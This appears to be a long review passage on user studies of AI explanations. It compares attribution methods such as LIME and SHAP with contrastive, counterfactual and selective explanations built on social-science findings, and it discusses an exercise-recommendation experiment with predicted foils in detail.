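# User studies of AI explanations designed on social-science principles

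## What is being compared and how it is measured

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of research that develops ways of telling people why an AI system produced a particular output. Most current systems learn their behaviour from data and store it in a very large number of numerical parameters, so even the engineers who built a system cannot tell why it produced an output just by inspecting them. A customer refused a loan, a doctor weighing a suggested diagnosis and an engineer looking for a fault may all want those reasons, though for different purposes.

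The most common technical approach to explaining a model has been the attribution output, which scores or highlights the input features that most influenced the model's output. In the influential review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) objected that most work in the field relied on researchers' own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, and proposed starting instead from what philosophers and psychologists had learned about how people explain things to each other. Researchers have since built explanations based on those findings and tested them on people, sometimes against attribution outputs and sometimes only against no explanation.

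### How attribution outputs work

Attribution methods usually explain one prediction at a time. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) defines the explanation as a list of numbers, one for each feature the model uses. The methods differ in how they calculate these numbers.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which treats the model as a black box. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, such as a text with words deleted at random, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. If f is the original model, g the simple one and π(z) the weight given to copy z, the fit minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies, with a cap on how many features g may use. The coefficients of g are the explanation.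 If the model predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might give positive coefficients to sneezing and headache, which pushed towards the prediction, and a negative one to the absence of fatigue, which pushed against it. These coefficients describe the model's behaviour only for inputs similar to that patient's.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average output, reveal the feature values of the case one at a time, and record how much each one changes the expected output. Because a feature's share can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. The scores add up exactly to the difference between the output for this case and the average output. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's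 score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average value, or w × (x − E[x]).

For images, the usual attribution output is a saliency map. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient of a network's score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel. A bright pixel on the map means that a small change to that pixel would move the score a lot. Such maps tend to be noisy, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a widely used related method, Grad-CAM, alongside them. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps from a late layer of the network, weights each by its average gradient, adds them together and keeps only the positive part, which yields a coarse heatmap over the image.

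These outputs can be very useful to someone checking a model. Ribeiro and colleagues looked at a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Using LIME, they found a fault that they could not have seen from accuracy figures alone. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

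LIME draws its altered copies of the input at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that this sampling adds uncertainty to the explanation. *The Explanation Game* (2019) presents a simple model for which SHAP gives substantial credit to a feature the model doesn't use. An experiment that compares a new design with LIME or SHAP therefore tests it against a particular output with its own defects, as well as against the general idea of scoring features.

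Miller's complaint would apply even if the scores were perfect, because an attribution output supports the model's answer without comparing it with any other. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) call any such explanation unilateral, whether it consists of scores, a heatmap or prose.

### How people explain things to each other

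Miller surveyed more than 250 publications and drew out a handful of findings that, in Miller's view, most AI researchers did not know.

The principle with the most influence on later designs is that explanations are contrastive. A person who asks why something happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than something else they had expected. The philosopher Peter Lipton called the actual event the fact and the expected alternative the foil. With an AI system, the fact is what the system did or advised. On Lipton's account, a good answer cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the events that led to the foil not happening. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, illustrates this with a program that labels a picture as a crow. A good attribution output would highlight the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. But someone who asks "why a crow and not a magpie?"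 needs to know a difference between the two, such as the magpie's white colouring, because a magpie also has a beak, feathers, wings and feet.

The right answer to a why-question depends on the foil, which people often leave unstated. One of Miller's examples is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The reply "because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the questioner wondered why she did not turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot is a reason to do either. Not all philosophers accept that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, hold that people sometimes ask a plain question because they are curious how something came about, and that contrastive questions mostly follow surprise.

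Explanations are also selective. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky used a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car crash in their experiments. Its full causal chain contains more than 20 events and 30 causes, but people explaining an event choose only one or two. They favour causes that are unusual, that someone intended, or that separate the fact from the foil. Faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere were both necessary for the 1986 Challenger disaster, but the seals seem a better explanation because oxygen is present at every launch. People also want causes rather than statistics. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most of the class did too.

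Explanation is also social. People usually explain things to each other in conversation, and they fit the explanation to what the listener already knows. In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, participants read a police report about a school fight and explained to someone else why a boy had attacked another person. They picked causes they believed the listener had not yet heard, and they changed their explanation when the listener's knowledge changed. Listeners assume that whatever they hear is relevant. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from the hours he spent studying. Adding irrelevant details made both high and low predictions less extreme. The effect disappeared when the experimenters told people that the details had been drawn at random.

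Miller treats explanations of actions separately, relying mainly on the work of the psychologist Bertram Malle. In Malle's theory, people first sort behaviour into intentional and unintentional. They explain unintentional behaviour, such as tripping, by giving causes. They explain intentional behaviour mostly by giving reasons, meaning the desires and beliefs the person acted on. They can also cite the background of those reasons, such as personality or culture, which Malle calls the causal history of reasons, or enabling factors, such as skill or opportunity, which explain how the action succeeded rather than why anyone attempted it. People also explain the behaviour of things without minds in this way. In 1944 Heider and Simmel showed participants a film of two triangles and a circle moving, and the participants described the shapes as having intentions and emotions.

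### One refusal, explained four ways

An invented example shows how the designs differ. A lender's model gives every applicant a score, and the average is 50. The lender offers an ordinary loan to applicants who score 45 or more, and a loan secured on their home to homeowners who score from 30 to 44. It refuses everyone else. The model adds one point for every £1,000 of income and one for every year in the current job. It subtracts two points for every £1,000 of debt and three for every missed payment.

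The applicant rents her flat and earns £30,000, against an average of £38,000. She owes £12,000 (average £9,000), has missed two payments (average one) and has been in her job for seven years (average five). Her score is 35, and the lender rejects her application.

| Design | What the applicant reads |
|---|---|
| Attribution output | Average score 50. Income −8, debts −6, missed payments −3, time in job +2. Your score: 35. |
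| Contrastive explanation, with a secured loan as the foil | You got a refusal rather than a secured loan because you do not own a home. |
| Counterfactual explanation | With an income of £40,000 you would have got an ordinary loan. |
| Selective explanation | Your debts of £12,000 took 6 points off your score. |

The attribution output follows the SHAP rule for linear models. She earns £8,000 less than average and each £1,000 is worth a point, so income contributes −8. The output fully accounts for the score, but it omits the one fact that keeps her from getting a secured loan, because home ownership is not part of the score. An attribution of the final decision would include that fact, but as one entry in a list. A complete explanation, which gives all the relevant causes or rules with no foil and no selection, would list every weight, both cut-offs and the condition about the home.

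A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have to change for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for automated decisions, and their first example is a refused loan. They wanted it to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time, without access to the model's internal logic. Ideally the change is as small as possible, which they express as the "closest possible world" in which the outcome differs. A decision usually has more than one counterfactual. Our applicant would also have reached 45 points with debts of £7,000, or with seventeen years in her job. The second is true but of little use to her. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving several counterfactuals and considering which features a person can change.

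A selective explanation shows only some of the reasons, chosen for the person who receives it. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) take three possible criteria from the psychological literature: relevance to the task, abnormality and changeability. The entry in the table uses changeability because it assumes that the applicant means to apply again. If she suspected a mistake in her credit record, the explanation should show her the missed payments instead. The design therefore depends on a guess about the recipient, and a poor guess hides information she needs.

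Loans do not involve an agent that acts over time, so the goal-based design needs another example. A hospital robot carrying blood samples turns away from the short corridor and takes a longer route. A goal-based explanation would be "It has to reach the laboratory by noon, and according to its map a door in the short corridor is locked." This gives a goal and a belief, which together make up a reason in Malle's sense. An attribution output for the same turn would list the sensor readings and route costs that most influenced the planner's choice. Another possible explanation is that the manufacturer built the robot to minimise delay. Miller classes such a standing preference as causal history, much like a person's personality trait.

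### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

Buçinca and colleagues warn against treating contrastive and counterfactual explanations as the same, as researchers often do. The foil in a contrastive explanation is an outcome that did not occur, whereas a counterfactual explanation starts from an input that did not occur and shows what the result would have been.

In the loan example, the applicant wants to know why she was refused rather than given a secured loan. A contrastive explanation holds her circumstances fixed and compares those two outcomes. Her income and debts would have been acceptable for a secured loan, and she was refused one only because she doesn't own a home. A program that searches for the smallest change in her finances may instead return the sentence about earning £40,000, which is accurate but describes how to get an ordinary loan, which she had not asked about.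 Someone could direct the search at her foil, the secured loan, and get "if you owned a home, you would have got a secured loan", which is close to the contrastive answer. But a counterfactual search can stop at whichever other outcome is nearest, without being given the foil that a contrastive explanation requires.

If the lender stops offering secured loans, every application ends in approval or refusal. Approval is then the only possible foil for a refusal and the only other outcome a change could produce, so whatever separates the two outcomes is also what would have to change. The contrastive explanation "refused rather than approved because your score is 10 points short" and the counterfactual "approved if you had earned £10,000 more" carry nearly the same information, although the counterfactual specifies one change that would be enough and its size. This is why Buçinca and colleagues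 regard the two designs as distinct when there are many possible outcomes, but consider the distinction blurred when there are only two.

Two-outcome tasks have another drawback for testing contrastive explanations. Miller reports Lipton's argument that answering "why P rather than not-P?" amounts to giving all the causes of P. When the foil is only the absence of the fact, it rules out few causes, so the explanation is not much shorter, although brevity was supposed to be one of the design's main advantages.

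### The argument under test

The case for building AI explanations on the human pattern has three premises.

1. People explain things to each other contrastively, selectively, in conversation and, where actions are concerned, by goals and reasons.
2. AI explanations of the same form are therefore easier for people to use.
3. Explanations that are easier to use give people a better understanding of the system and lead them to better decisions.

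Miller's review contains a great deal of evidence about how people explain, but Miller concludes only that the findings have the potential to improve explanatory agents in many cases. Most of the experiments reviewed recorded which explanations people gave, asked for or preferred, and few measured what a listener could do afterwards. Even if human conversation has all the features Miller describes, it remains an open question whether copying them into software helps anyone.

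There are decent reasons to expect contrastive and selective explanations to improve decisions. A foil shows which part of the matter the questioner has not understood, so the answer can address that part and leave out whatever the two outcomes have in common. The shorter answer should also take less effort to study. Lai and colleagues cite work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weigh the effort of studying an explanation against simply deferring to the AI. If studying takes less effort, more people should do it, and more of them should notice when the advice is wrong. In the experiment on irrelevant details, surplus information weakened the inferences people drew from the relevant part, which also supports selection.

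Other findings in the same literature suggest the opposite. Lombrozo gave participants a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several, and they tended to choose the single disease even when the information given made the combination more likely. A simple explanation can therefore be attractive and wrong. Kulesza and colleagues tested a program that recommended songs and found that people understood it most accurately when explanations were both correct and complete, although these took more effort to use. Participants least liked correct explanations with causes missing, which is a problem for selection in particular because it involves leaving causes out.

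A human explainer can often infer the foil from tone of voice or the shared situation, but software usually has to guess it or ask for it. A contrastive answer built on the wrong foil may be worse than a full list of causes, which at least includes the one that matters.

The most serious doubt, to my reading of the argument's structure, concerns what human explanations are for.

People often explain to persuade, to reassure or to manage an impression. Miller notes that a less likely but more convincing explanation might win a person's trust better than the true cause. But an AI's advice improves a person's decision only if the person can tell good advice from bad. Lai and colleagues point out that human explainers rarely try to help listeners detect the explainer's flaws, and suggest that this goal may conflict with human-like explanation. The qualities that make an explanation easy to follow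 could also make people accept it too readily.

### What the experiments measure

"Better understanding and decisions" covers several outcomes, and a design can improve one while leaving another unchanged or making it worse.

Behaviour prediction is the most direct test of whether a person understands a system. The experimenter presents a new case and asks what the model or agent will do. In the loan example, participants might study ten explained decisions and then predict the model's decision on an eleventh applicant. The correct answer is whatever the model does, even if the model is mistaken. The test fits Heider's view that people look for explanations to form a stable picture they can use for prediction and control. It is less useful when the new cases closely resemble the explained ones, because participants can then succeed from memory.

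Decision accuracy is the share of a person's final decisions that are correct when an AI assists them. A decision is correct if it matches the truth about the case, such as whether a borrower would repay, regardless of what the AI recommended. People can score high without understanding the explanations. For example, Buçinca and colleagues used a simulated AI that was right in about 71% of cases, on a task where unaided people were right in about 30%. A participant who copied every recommendation without reading the explanations would have scored about 71%.

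Many researchers also report over-reliance, the share of cases with wrong AI advice in which the person follows it. A participant who follows all AI advice has an over-reliance of 100%. The measure counts agreement regardless of its cause, so a loan officer who would have made the same mistake alone still counts as over-relying. Someone who rejects all advice, good and bad, gets zero, the best possible score, so over-reliance makes sense only alongside decision accuracy.

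Another outcome is the skill a person retains without the AI. Buçinca and colleagues measured it by giving participants five tasks without AI, 14 with the form of help their group received, and five more without AI. They compared the groups' performance on the last five tasks, adjusting for performance on the first five. This shows whether people learned something about the task that they could use alone, but not whether they understood the model. It also cannot show whether the learning lasts, because the test took place in the same session.

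Finally, participants may rate the explanation, the system or their own experience, often on a five-point scale. Typical questions concern trust, usefulness, mental effort and perceived understanding, which is how well people say they understand the system. Ratings bear on whether people will willingly use a tool, but higher ratings do not always accompany better performance. Philosophers distinguished real understanding from claimed understanding well before the AI experiments. Walton, in work that Miller reviews, makes this distinction and proposes that the explainer test the listener. Scriven adds that the test should contain new questions, since a person can repeat an explanation without understanding it.

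### Why designs have to meet head to head

Many experiments include a control group that gets no explanation and compare each design with that group. A design that beats the control group is not necessarily better than one that does not.

Suppose three groups take the same test. The group without an explanation averages 50%, the group with design B 56%, and the group with design A 58%. Each average has a standard error of 2.5 points, a measure of how much it would vary by chance if someone repeated the study. The standard error of the difference between two groups is then √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 times that figure, or about 7 points.

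Finding out which of two explanation designs is better requires a head-to-head comparison, a statistical test of one design directly against the other. In one example, design A beats no explanation by 8 points, which is statistically significant, and design B beats it by 6, which is not. This doesn't show that A works and B does not, because the two designs differ by only 2 points. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −5 to +9, so B could well be the better design.

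The same pattern occurs in real data. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, one group made their own choices first and then received explanations contrasting those choices with the AI's. On the final tasks without AI, this group averaged 43%, significantly above the 32% averaged by people who had never had AI help. People who received unilateral explanations averaged 39%, which was not significantly above 32% after correction for multiple comparisons. A direct test found no significant difference between the two kinds of explanation, with an estimated gap of 0.16 standard deviations and an interval from −0.08 to 0.40. That interval includes a modest advantage for contrastive explanations, so the result does not show that the two designs are equally effective.

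Comparing people who receive AI advice and an explanation with people who have no AI mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the advice. To isolate the explanation, the control group must receive the same advice without one. A comparison between two kinds of explanation can also mix several effects. A contrastive explanation is often shorter than a unilateral one and also mentions a second option, so a difference in results could come from the contrast, the brevity or the mention of an alternative.

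## Contrasting the AI's advice with the choice a person would probably make

A contrastive explanation compares an AI system's advice with an alternative, called the foil. The system can ask for the user's own choice first and use that as the foil, or it can use the runner-up among the options it scored. Buçinca and colleagues instead used software to predict what a person would probably choose, and made that prediction the foil. They tested the resulting explanations on 628 people, comparing them with unilateral explanations, which justify only the AI's advice. Earlier user studies of contrastive explanations had produced mixed results.

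### Two earlier tests

In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) showed more than 200 people examples of a system at work, with automatically generated explanations, and then tested how well they understood it. Some participants read why the system had behaved as it did, while others read a contrastive explanation of why it had not behaved in some other way. The "why" explanations led to better understanding and more trust. People who read "why not" explanations understood the system less well but still performed adequately.

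The participants' inexperience may be part of the reason. People new to a system have few expectations about it, so they have no particular alternative in mind. They need to work out the system's rules, and an explanation about a single alternative covers only some of them.

Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, used a task with eight possible answers. Their neural network takes a three-second clip of an actor speaking a neutral sentence and labels the emotion, such as happy, sad or angry. They explained its labels in three ways, each of which involves a second emotion as the foil:

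- A contrastive saliency map starts from the ordinary heatmap s(y) for the predicted emotion and multiplies it, point by point, by 1 − s(γ), where s(γ) is the heatmap for the foil. Moments that matter for both emotions therefore fade. Participants saw the result as a coloured bar alongside the spoken words.
- A comparison recording lets the participant hear the same actor speak the same words with a different emotion.
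- Contrastive cues describe how the two clips differ in six qualities of the voice, including loudness, pitch and speaking rate. Compared with a happy voice, for example, an angry one is louder, shriller and slower, with a similar pitch.

Zhang and Lim recruited 175 people and left out 14 who never played a clip. After a practice session, each participant labelled the emotion in 16 clips, with no explanation, with the map, with the recording, with the recording and cues, or with all three. The researchers hid the network's label because people in a pilot study had tended to copy it. They measured how much confidence participants placed on the correct emotion.

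The group with recordings and cues did significantly better than the group with no explanation (p = 0.0007). The effect of recordings alone was not significant at the study's strict threshold of 0.005 (p = 0.016). Neither the saliency map nor all three explanations together significantly improved performance, although participants rated the full set as more helpful than no explanation.

These results do not show that contrasts work in words but not in heatmaps, because Zhang and Lim compared each design with no explanation and did not establish that recordings with cues are better than the map. All their explanations were contrastive, so they could not test whether the contrast itself helped. They also used only clips that the network had labelled correctly, which means participants never saw an explanation for a wrong answer.

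### How the system chooses a foil and explains the difference

Buçinca and colleagues wanted to know whether AI advice could improve people's skills at a task. They cite an earlier experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people who received AI recommendations with explanations did not improve, even though the explanations contained facts they could have learned. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that such explanations fail to address what each reader has misunderstood.

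Participants chose the best of seven exercises for an invented person. The researchers wanted the task to resemble choosing a medical treatment, with several considerations to balance, but to be easy enough for people without training. One invented person, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys group and indoor activities. The AI suggests pilates, while the predicted human choice is resistance training.

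The system that explains this advice has four modules. The task model chooses the fact, which here is the recommended exercise. It gives every exercise y a score for the person x:

f(x, y) = w₁g₁(x, y) + w₂g₂(x, y) + … + w₇g₇(x, y)

Each g measures one aspect of how well the exercise fits the person, and each w is the weight of that aspect. The seven aspects fall into three groups:

- Two cover intensity. If x and y are the intensity the person can manage and the intensity the exercise demands, they are min(0, x − y), a penalty for exercises that are too hard, and min(0, y − x), a penalty for exercises that are too easy.
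- Three cover the goals of cardiovascular fitness, muscle and flexibility. For a goal the person has, the value is y − x, plus 1 if the two are equal. For any other goal it is zero.
- Two cover preferences for indoor or outdoor exercise and for company or solitude. Each is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

The weights came from an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement, who ranked exercises for 12 invented people, yielding 322 pairwise comparisons. Buçinca and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the expert's preference in each pair from the difference in g, and used its coefficients as the weights. For people left out of the training data, the classifier predicted 86% of the expert's comparisons correctly.

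The human model predicts a layperson's answer. It uses the same scoring function with its own weights, which the researchers learned from 100 choices by 20 untrained people. It predicted 69% of comparisons correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The foil is the exercise that scores highest under these weights, excluding the one the AI recommends.

The contrast module then works out where the two exercises differ. For each aspect i it calculates

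Δᵢ = wᵢgᵢ(x, fact) − wᵢgᵢ(x, foil)

with the expert's weights. A positive value means that the recommended exercise is better in that respect, and a negative value means that the foil is better. The following table works this out for Natalie with small illustrative numbers, which are not the system's actual weights. Suppose that both of her goals have the value 1, that pilates fully serves flexibility (1) and half serves muscle building (0.5), and that resistance training fully serves muscle building (1) and does nothing for flexibility (0).

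| Aspect | Expert's weight | Fit of pilates | Fit of resistance training | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Muscle building | 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −3 |
| Flexibility | 2 | 1 | −1 | +4 |
| Indoors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| In a group | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total score | | 3 | 2 | +1 |

Pilates wins by one point. If laypeople give muscle building a weight of 3 instead of the expert's 2 and agree on everything else, pilates scores 2.5 for them and resistance training scores 3. Resistance training is then the predicted human choice, so it becomes the foil. The two differ only in flexibility, which favours pilates, and muscle building, which favours resistance training.

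The presentation module, the language model GPT-4, turns this into prose. It receives Natalie's description, the two exercises and the lists of aspects in which each is better. It is instructed to acknowledge the foil's advantages first, then explain only the aspects in which the recommended exercise is better, and supply any background knowledge the reader needs. For Natalie, GPT-4 first writes that resistance training may build more muscle, then that pilates lengthens the muscles and makes them more elastic, which suits her wish for flexibility. It omits intensity, company and the indoor setting because the exercises do not differ in these aspects.

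For the unilateral version, GPT-4 received only Natalie's description, the recommended exercise and a list of what the expert considers. Its explanation gives three reasons for pilates: the intensity suits her fitness, it builds both strength and flexibility, and people usually do it indoors in a group. The explanation doesn't compare pilates with resistance training.

### What people learned

Buçinca and colleagues randomly assigned participants to five groups, which differed in the help they received during the 14 tasks between the two unaided tests. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its mistakes. It gave the right answer in ten of the 14 tasks. In the other four, it recommended a wrong exercise that the human model ranked highly, so its errors resembled those people tend to make.

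The main measure was the adjusted score on the second unaided test.

| Group | Help during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards, without help | Advantage over no AI, in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted foil | AI's suggestion contrasted with the human model's prediction, under the label "Many people's choice" | 47% | 0.65 (0.37 to 0.94) |
| Foil entered by the user | Participant chooses first, then sees the AI's suggestion contrasted with that choice | 43% | 0.47 (0.19 to 0.74) |
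| Random foil | Same layout as for the predicted foil, but with a foil picked at random | 41% | 0.40 (0.13 to 0.67) |
| Unilateral | AI's suggestion with reasons in its favour | 39% | 0.30 (0.03 to 0.57) |
| No AI | None | 32% | |

The most important comparison is between the predicted foil and the unilateral explanation. People who had seen predicted foils scored 8 percentage points higher, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations (interval 0.11 to 0.60) that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.02). This is a modest gain, equal to 0.4 of a question per person on a five-question test, but it came from only 14 tasks. Both groups received the same recommendations, so the difference must come from the explanations that accompanied them.

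The advantages over the group without AI are less certain. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 people and excluded more than a fifth of them, mostly for not paying attention. They dropped anyone whose typical answer took under four seconds or who spent more than two and a half minutes on a single task. In the four AI groups only, they also dropped people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise. Because weak performers stayed in the group without AI, this rule may have exaggerated the benefit of having AI at all. It is less of a problem for comparisons among the AI groups, because it applied to all of them.

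The benefit also appeared larger for open-minded participants. Before the tasks, participants completed a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to weigh new evidence and other people's views against one's own beliefs. Among those who saw predicted foils, high scorers got 52% right afterwards and low scorers 42%, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations (0.11 to 0.84). In the unilateral group, the figures were 40% and 38%. The predicted foil's advantage was therefore 12 points for high scorers and 4 for low scorers. But the reported tests only compare high and low scorers within each group, so they don't establish that these advantages differ. A separate questionnaire on enjoyment of effortful thinking showed no such pattern.

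### Decisions made with the AI did not improve

Buçinca and colleagues found no sign that people who learned more from an explanation also made better decisions while using it. Decision accuracy during the 14 tasks was 56% with the predicted foil and 58% with the unilateral explanation, a difference of −0.15 standard deviations (interval −0.39 to 0.10). The group that entered its own foil reached 57%. All three groups did much better than people without AI (31%) but worse than the AI alone (71.4%).

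Over-reliance was 58% with both the predicted foil and the unilateral explanation, with an estimated difference of 0.03 standard deviations (−0.22 to 0.27). The other two contrastive groups were close, at 54% and 59%. On tasks where the AI was wrong, people with AI help answered correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for the group without AI.

The experiment was a poor test of whether a contrast can protect people from bad advice. Whenever the AI recommended a wrong exercise, the predicted foil was an even worse one, so the explanation compared two wrong exercises and never included the right answer. Buçinca and colleagues give this as a probable reason why they saw no reduction in over-reliance, whereas earlier researchers had sometimes found that a second opinion helps. They suggest testing foils that are better than the AI's advice. Another approach to the same problem is to present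 evidence for and against each option, without a recommendation.

Their other reply is that the AI's errors were deliberately plausible, so some participants who "followed" the wrong advice would have made the same choice unaided. This raises the over-reliance figure in every group, but it does not explain why the groups were so similar.

Participants who rejected the AI's suggestion were also more likely to pick the foil if the explanation had shown it. They picked random foils about as often as predicted ones, so simply mentioning an exercise seems to have made people consider it. The predicted foil was never correct, so everyone who picked it chose a wrong answer.

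Participants in the group that entered its own foil could have entered the right answer. Earlier studies had found that people who decide before seeing the AI's advice are less likely to follow it when it is wrong, but this group's over-reliance was still 59%. Buçinca and colleagues think the explanations may have been too persuasive because they gave specific reasons why the participant's own choice was inferior. This is a serious drawback of contrasting the advice with a person's own choice, because the system can give equally specific reasons against a correct one.

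Participants who saw a contrast before deciding reported feeling freer in their choices than those given unilateral explanations, and about as free as those with no AI. They did not feel more competent or closer to the AI than the unilateral group. The group that had to choose first felt less competent and less connected to the AI than the other AI groups did. Ratings did not differ significantly between predicted and random foils, and how competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they learned.

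### Whether anticipating the person's choice was what helped

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the learning gain to the foil matching what people were likely to be thinking. The group with random foils is the best check on this. Its explanations had the same layout and label as those with predicted foils and also mentioned two exercises, so any advantage of the predicted foil should come from the foil itself. People shown the predicted foil gained 6 points more, or 0.26 standard deviations, with an uncorrected interval from 0.02 to 0.50. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

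On average, the contrastive format with a random foil scored 2 points higher than the unilateral explanation, and a well-chosen foil added another 6. If these estimates are about right, the format alone helps little and most of the benefit depends on the choice of foil. However, the evidence for the 6-point gain is weaker than the evidence for the total 8-point gain.

The paper responds that its random foils were too good, because almost any exercise meets some of a person's needs and is therefore worth considering. It predicts a wider gap in medicine, where a treatment picked at random would usually be absurd. This is plausible, but a wider gap there would mainly show that absurd foils are useless.

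Another difficulty is that a predicted foil tends to be a strong alternative as well as a likely human choice. In a check on 1,000 invented people, the human model's foil matched the task model's second choice of exercise about 63% of the time, so a system with no model of human thinking would usually have produced the same contrast. Participants may have learned more simply because they could learn finer distinctions by comparing two similarly good options than by comparing a good option with a poor one. A group that always saw the task model's second choice could have settled this, but the experiment did not include one.

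The group that entered its own foil did not learn significantly more than the predicted-foil or unilateral groups, even though its foil was what the participant had in mind. This suggests that fit is not all that matters. The group averaged 43%, against 47% for the predicted foil, and the difference was not significant (0.18 standard deviations, from −0.07 to 0.43). It also saw fewer contrasts, which may partly explain the result, because the system showed a unilateral explanation whenever the participant's choice matched the AI's. Its members did learn something, since their first choices moved closer to the expert's ranking over the 14 tasks, while those of the group without AI showed no overall improvement.

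The human model was also rather crude. The 20 people whose choices it learned from often disagreed with each other, and on average they chose the right exercise 30% of the time. The model combined their choices, which partly cancelled out individual errors, and picked the right exercise for 60% of a new set of invented people. When the model's first choice matched the AI's correct advice, it could not serve as a foil, so Buçinca and colleagues used the model's second choice. The explanation could therefore describe an exercise as "many people's choice" even though the model did not rank it first. Explanations based on these rough predictions still beat unilateral ones, which is encouraging for the idea, and the authors expect a model fitted to each individual to do better.

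Finally, the comparison does not show that contrastive explanations are better than attribution outputs, because the unilateral explanation was a short text by GPT-4, without scores or any indication of which reason weighed most. For the contrastive text, GPT-4 received the aspects selected using the expert's weights, but for the unilateral text it had to find the reasons itself. Some of the gain could therefore come from this extra guidance rather than from the contrast. A stricter control would have given GPT-4 the aspects that contributed most to the recommended exercise's score and asked for a text without a foil.

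### Attempts to personalise the foil

The closest studies from 2026 extend the idea but do not repeat the comparison between contrastive and unilateral explanations. Some are relevant to how well software could guess the choice an individual would probably make.

Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people infer the alternative behind a "why" question. About 50 participants read 15 short scenes, each followed by a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?", and chose which of three alternatives they thought the questioner had in mind. Their choices correlated most strongly (0.82) with other groups' judgements of what could have happened instead, made after learning the outcome. The correlation was 0.62 with judgements of which alternative was most similar to the event, and 0.58 with expectations formed before the outcome was known. This gives some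 support to Buçinca and colleagues' view that the nearest alternative is not necessarily the one a person has in mind, although similarity between everyday events is different from closeness in a model's scores.

Language models were unreliable at the same task. GPT-5.2 agreed with the most common human answer in 10 of the 15 scenes and the older Llama-3.1-70B in 12, where random guessing would average five. Newer models may do better, but people disagreed about some scenes, and an explanation that addresses the most common foil won't address the alternative everyone else had in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that chatbot users may need to state the foil explicitly. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), on software agents with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, likewise recommends that users be able to ask why the agent did one thing instead of another. Asking such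 a question demands less of users than the procedure in the exercise experiment, where people had to commit to a choice before they saw any advice, so the poor ratings of that procedure may not apply to it.

A chatbot for students uses predicted foils in conversation. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) assigned 85 participants to an ordinary chatbot or to one of three modes meant to make them think harder. The contrastive mode, which draws on the work of Buçinca and colleagues, presents a likely misconception or a counterargument for the student to answer. Another mode gives step-by-step hints, and the third has students explain the material in their own words. Participants learned least with the ordinary chatbot, although they felt they understood the material well, and they learned most with hints. The experiment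 provides little evidence about the effect of the foil itself, because each group had around 21 people and the contrastive mode combined foils with counterarguments and questions.

Software can also infer a person's misconception from their behaviour. In *Fix the Mind, Not the Move*, Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses a person's behaviour during a long task to infer which mistaken belief would explain their errors, then offers a correction of only that belief. In their user study, it corrected 90% of the students' misconceptions and improved their performance. This is close to what a personalised foil should achieve, and it suggests that software can identify individual misunderstandings when it has enough behaviour to analyse. However, the correction need not be a contrast, so the result is not evidence for contrastive explanations in particular.

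Advice tailored to the individual may also be harder to resist. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), the share of people who reconsidered a decision rose from 35.0% to 59.2% when the AI adapted its arguments to their circumstances. If the advice is wrong, this effect would increase over-reliance, so an experiment on personalised foils should include tasks in which the person is right and the AI is wrong.

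## Counterfactual explanations tested against feature importance

A counterfactual explanation changes the input, whereas the explanation in the exercise experiment compared two recommendations for the same person. Researchers have tested counterfactuals directly against attribution outputs more often than they have tested the other designs this way. Counterfactual images did better than heatmaps in a medical task, but for tables of data, counterfactuals have mostly done no better than importance scores.

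### How a program finds a counterfactual

The program searches for an input x′ that is as close as possible to the real input x but gets a different output:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) being the other output

Here f is the model and d measures how far apart two inputs are. The program usually puts all features on a common scale first, because a change of ten square metres is not comparable to a change of ten bathrooms. If the output is a number, such as a price, someone has to set a threshold for the new output to cross.

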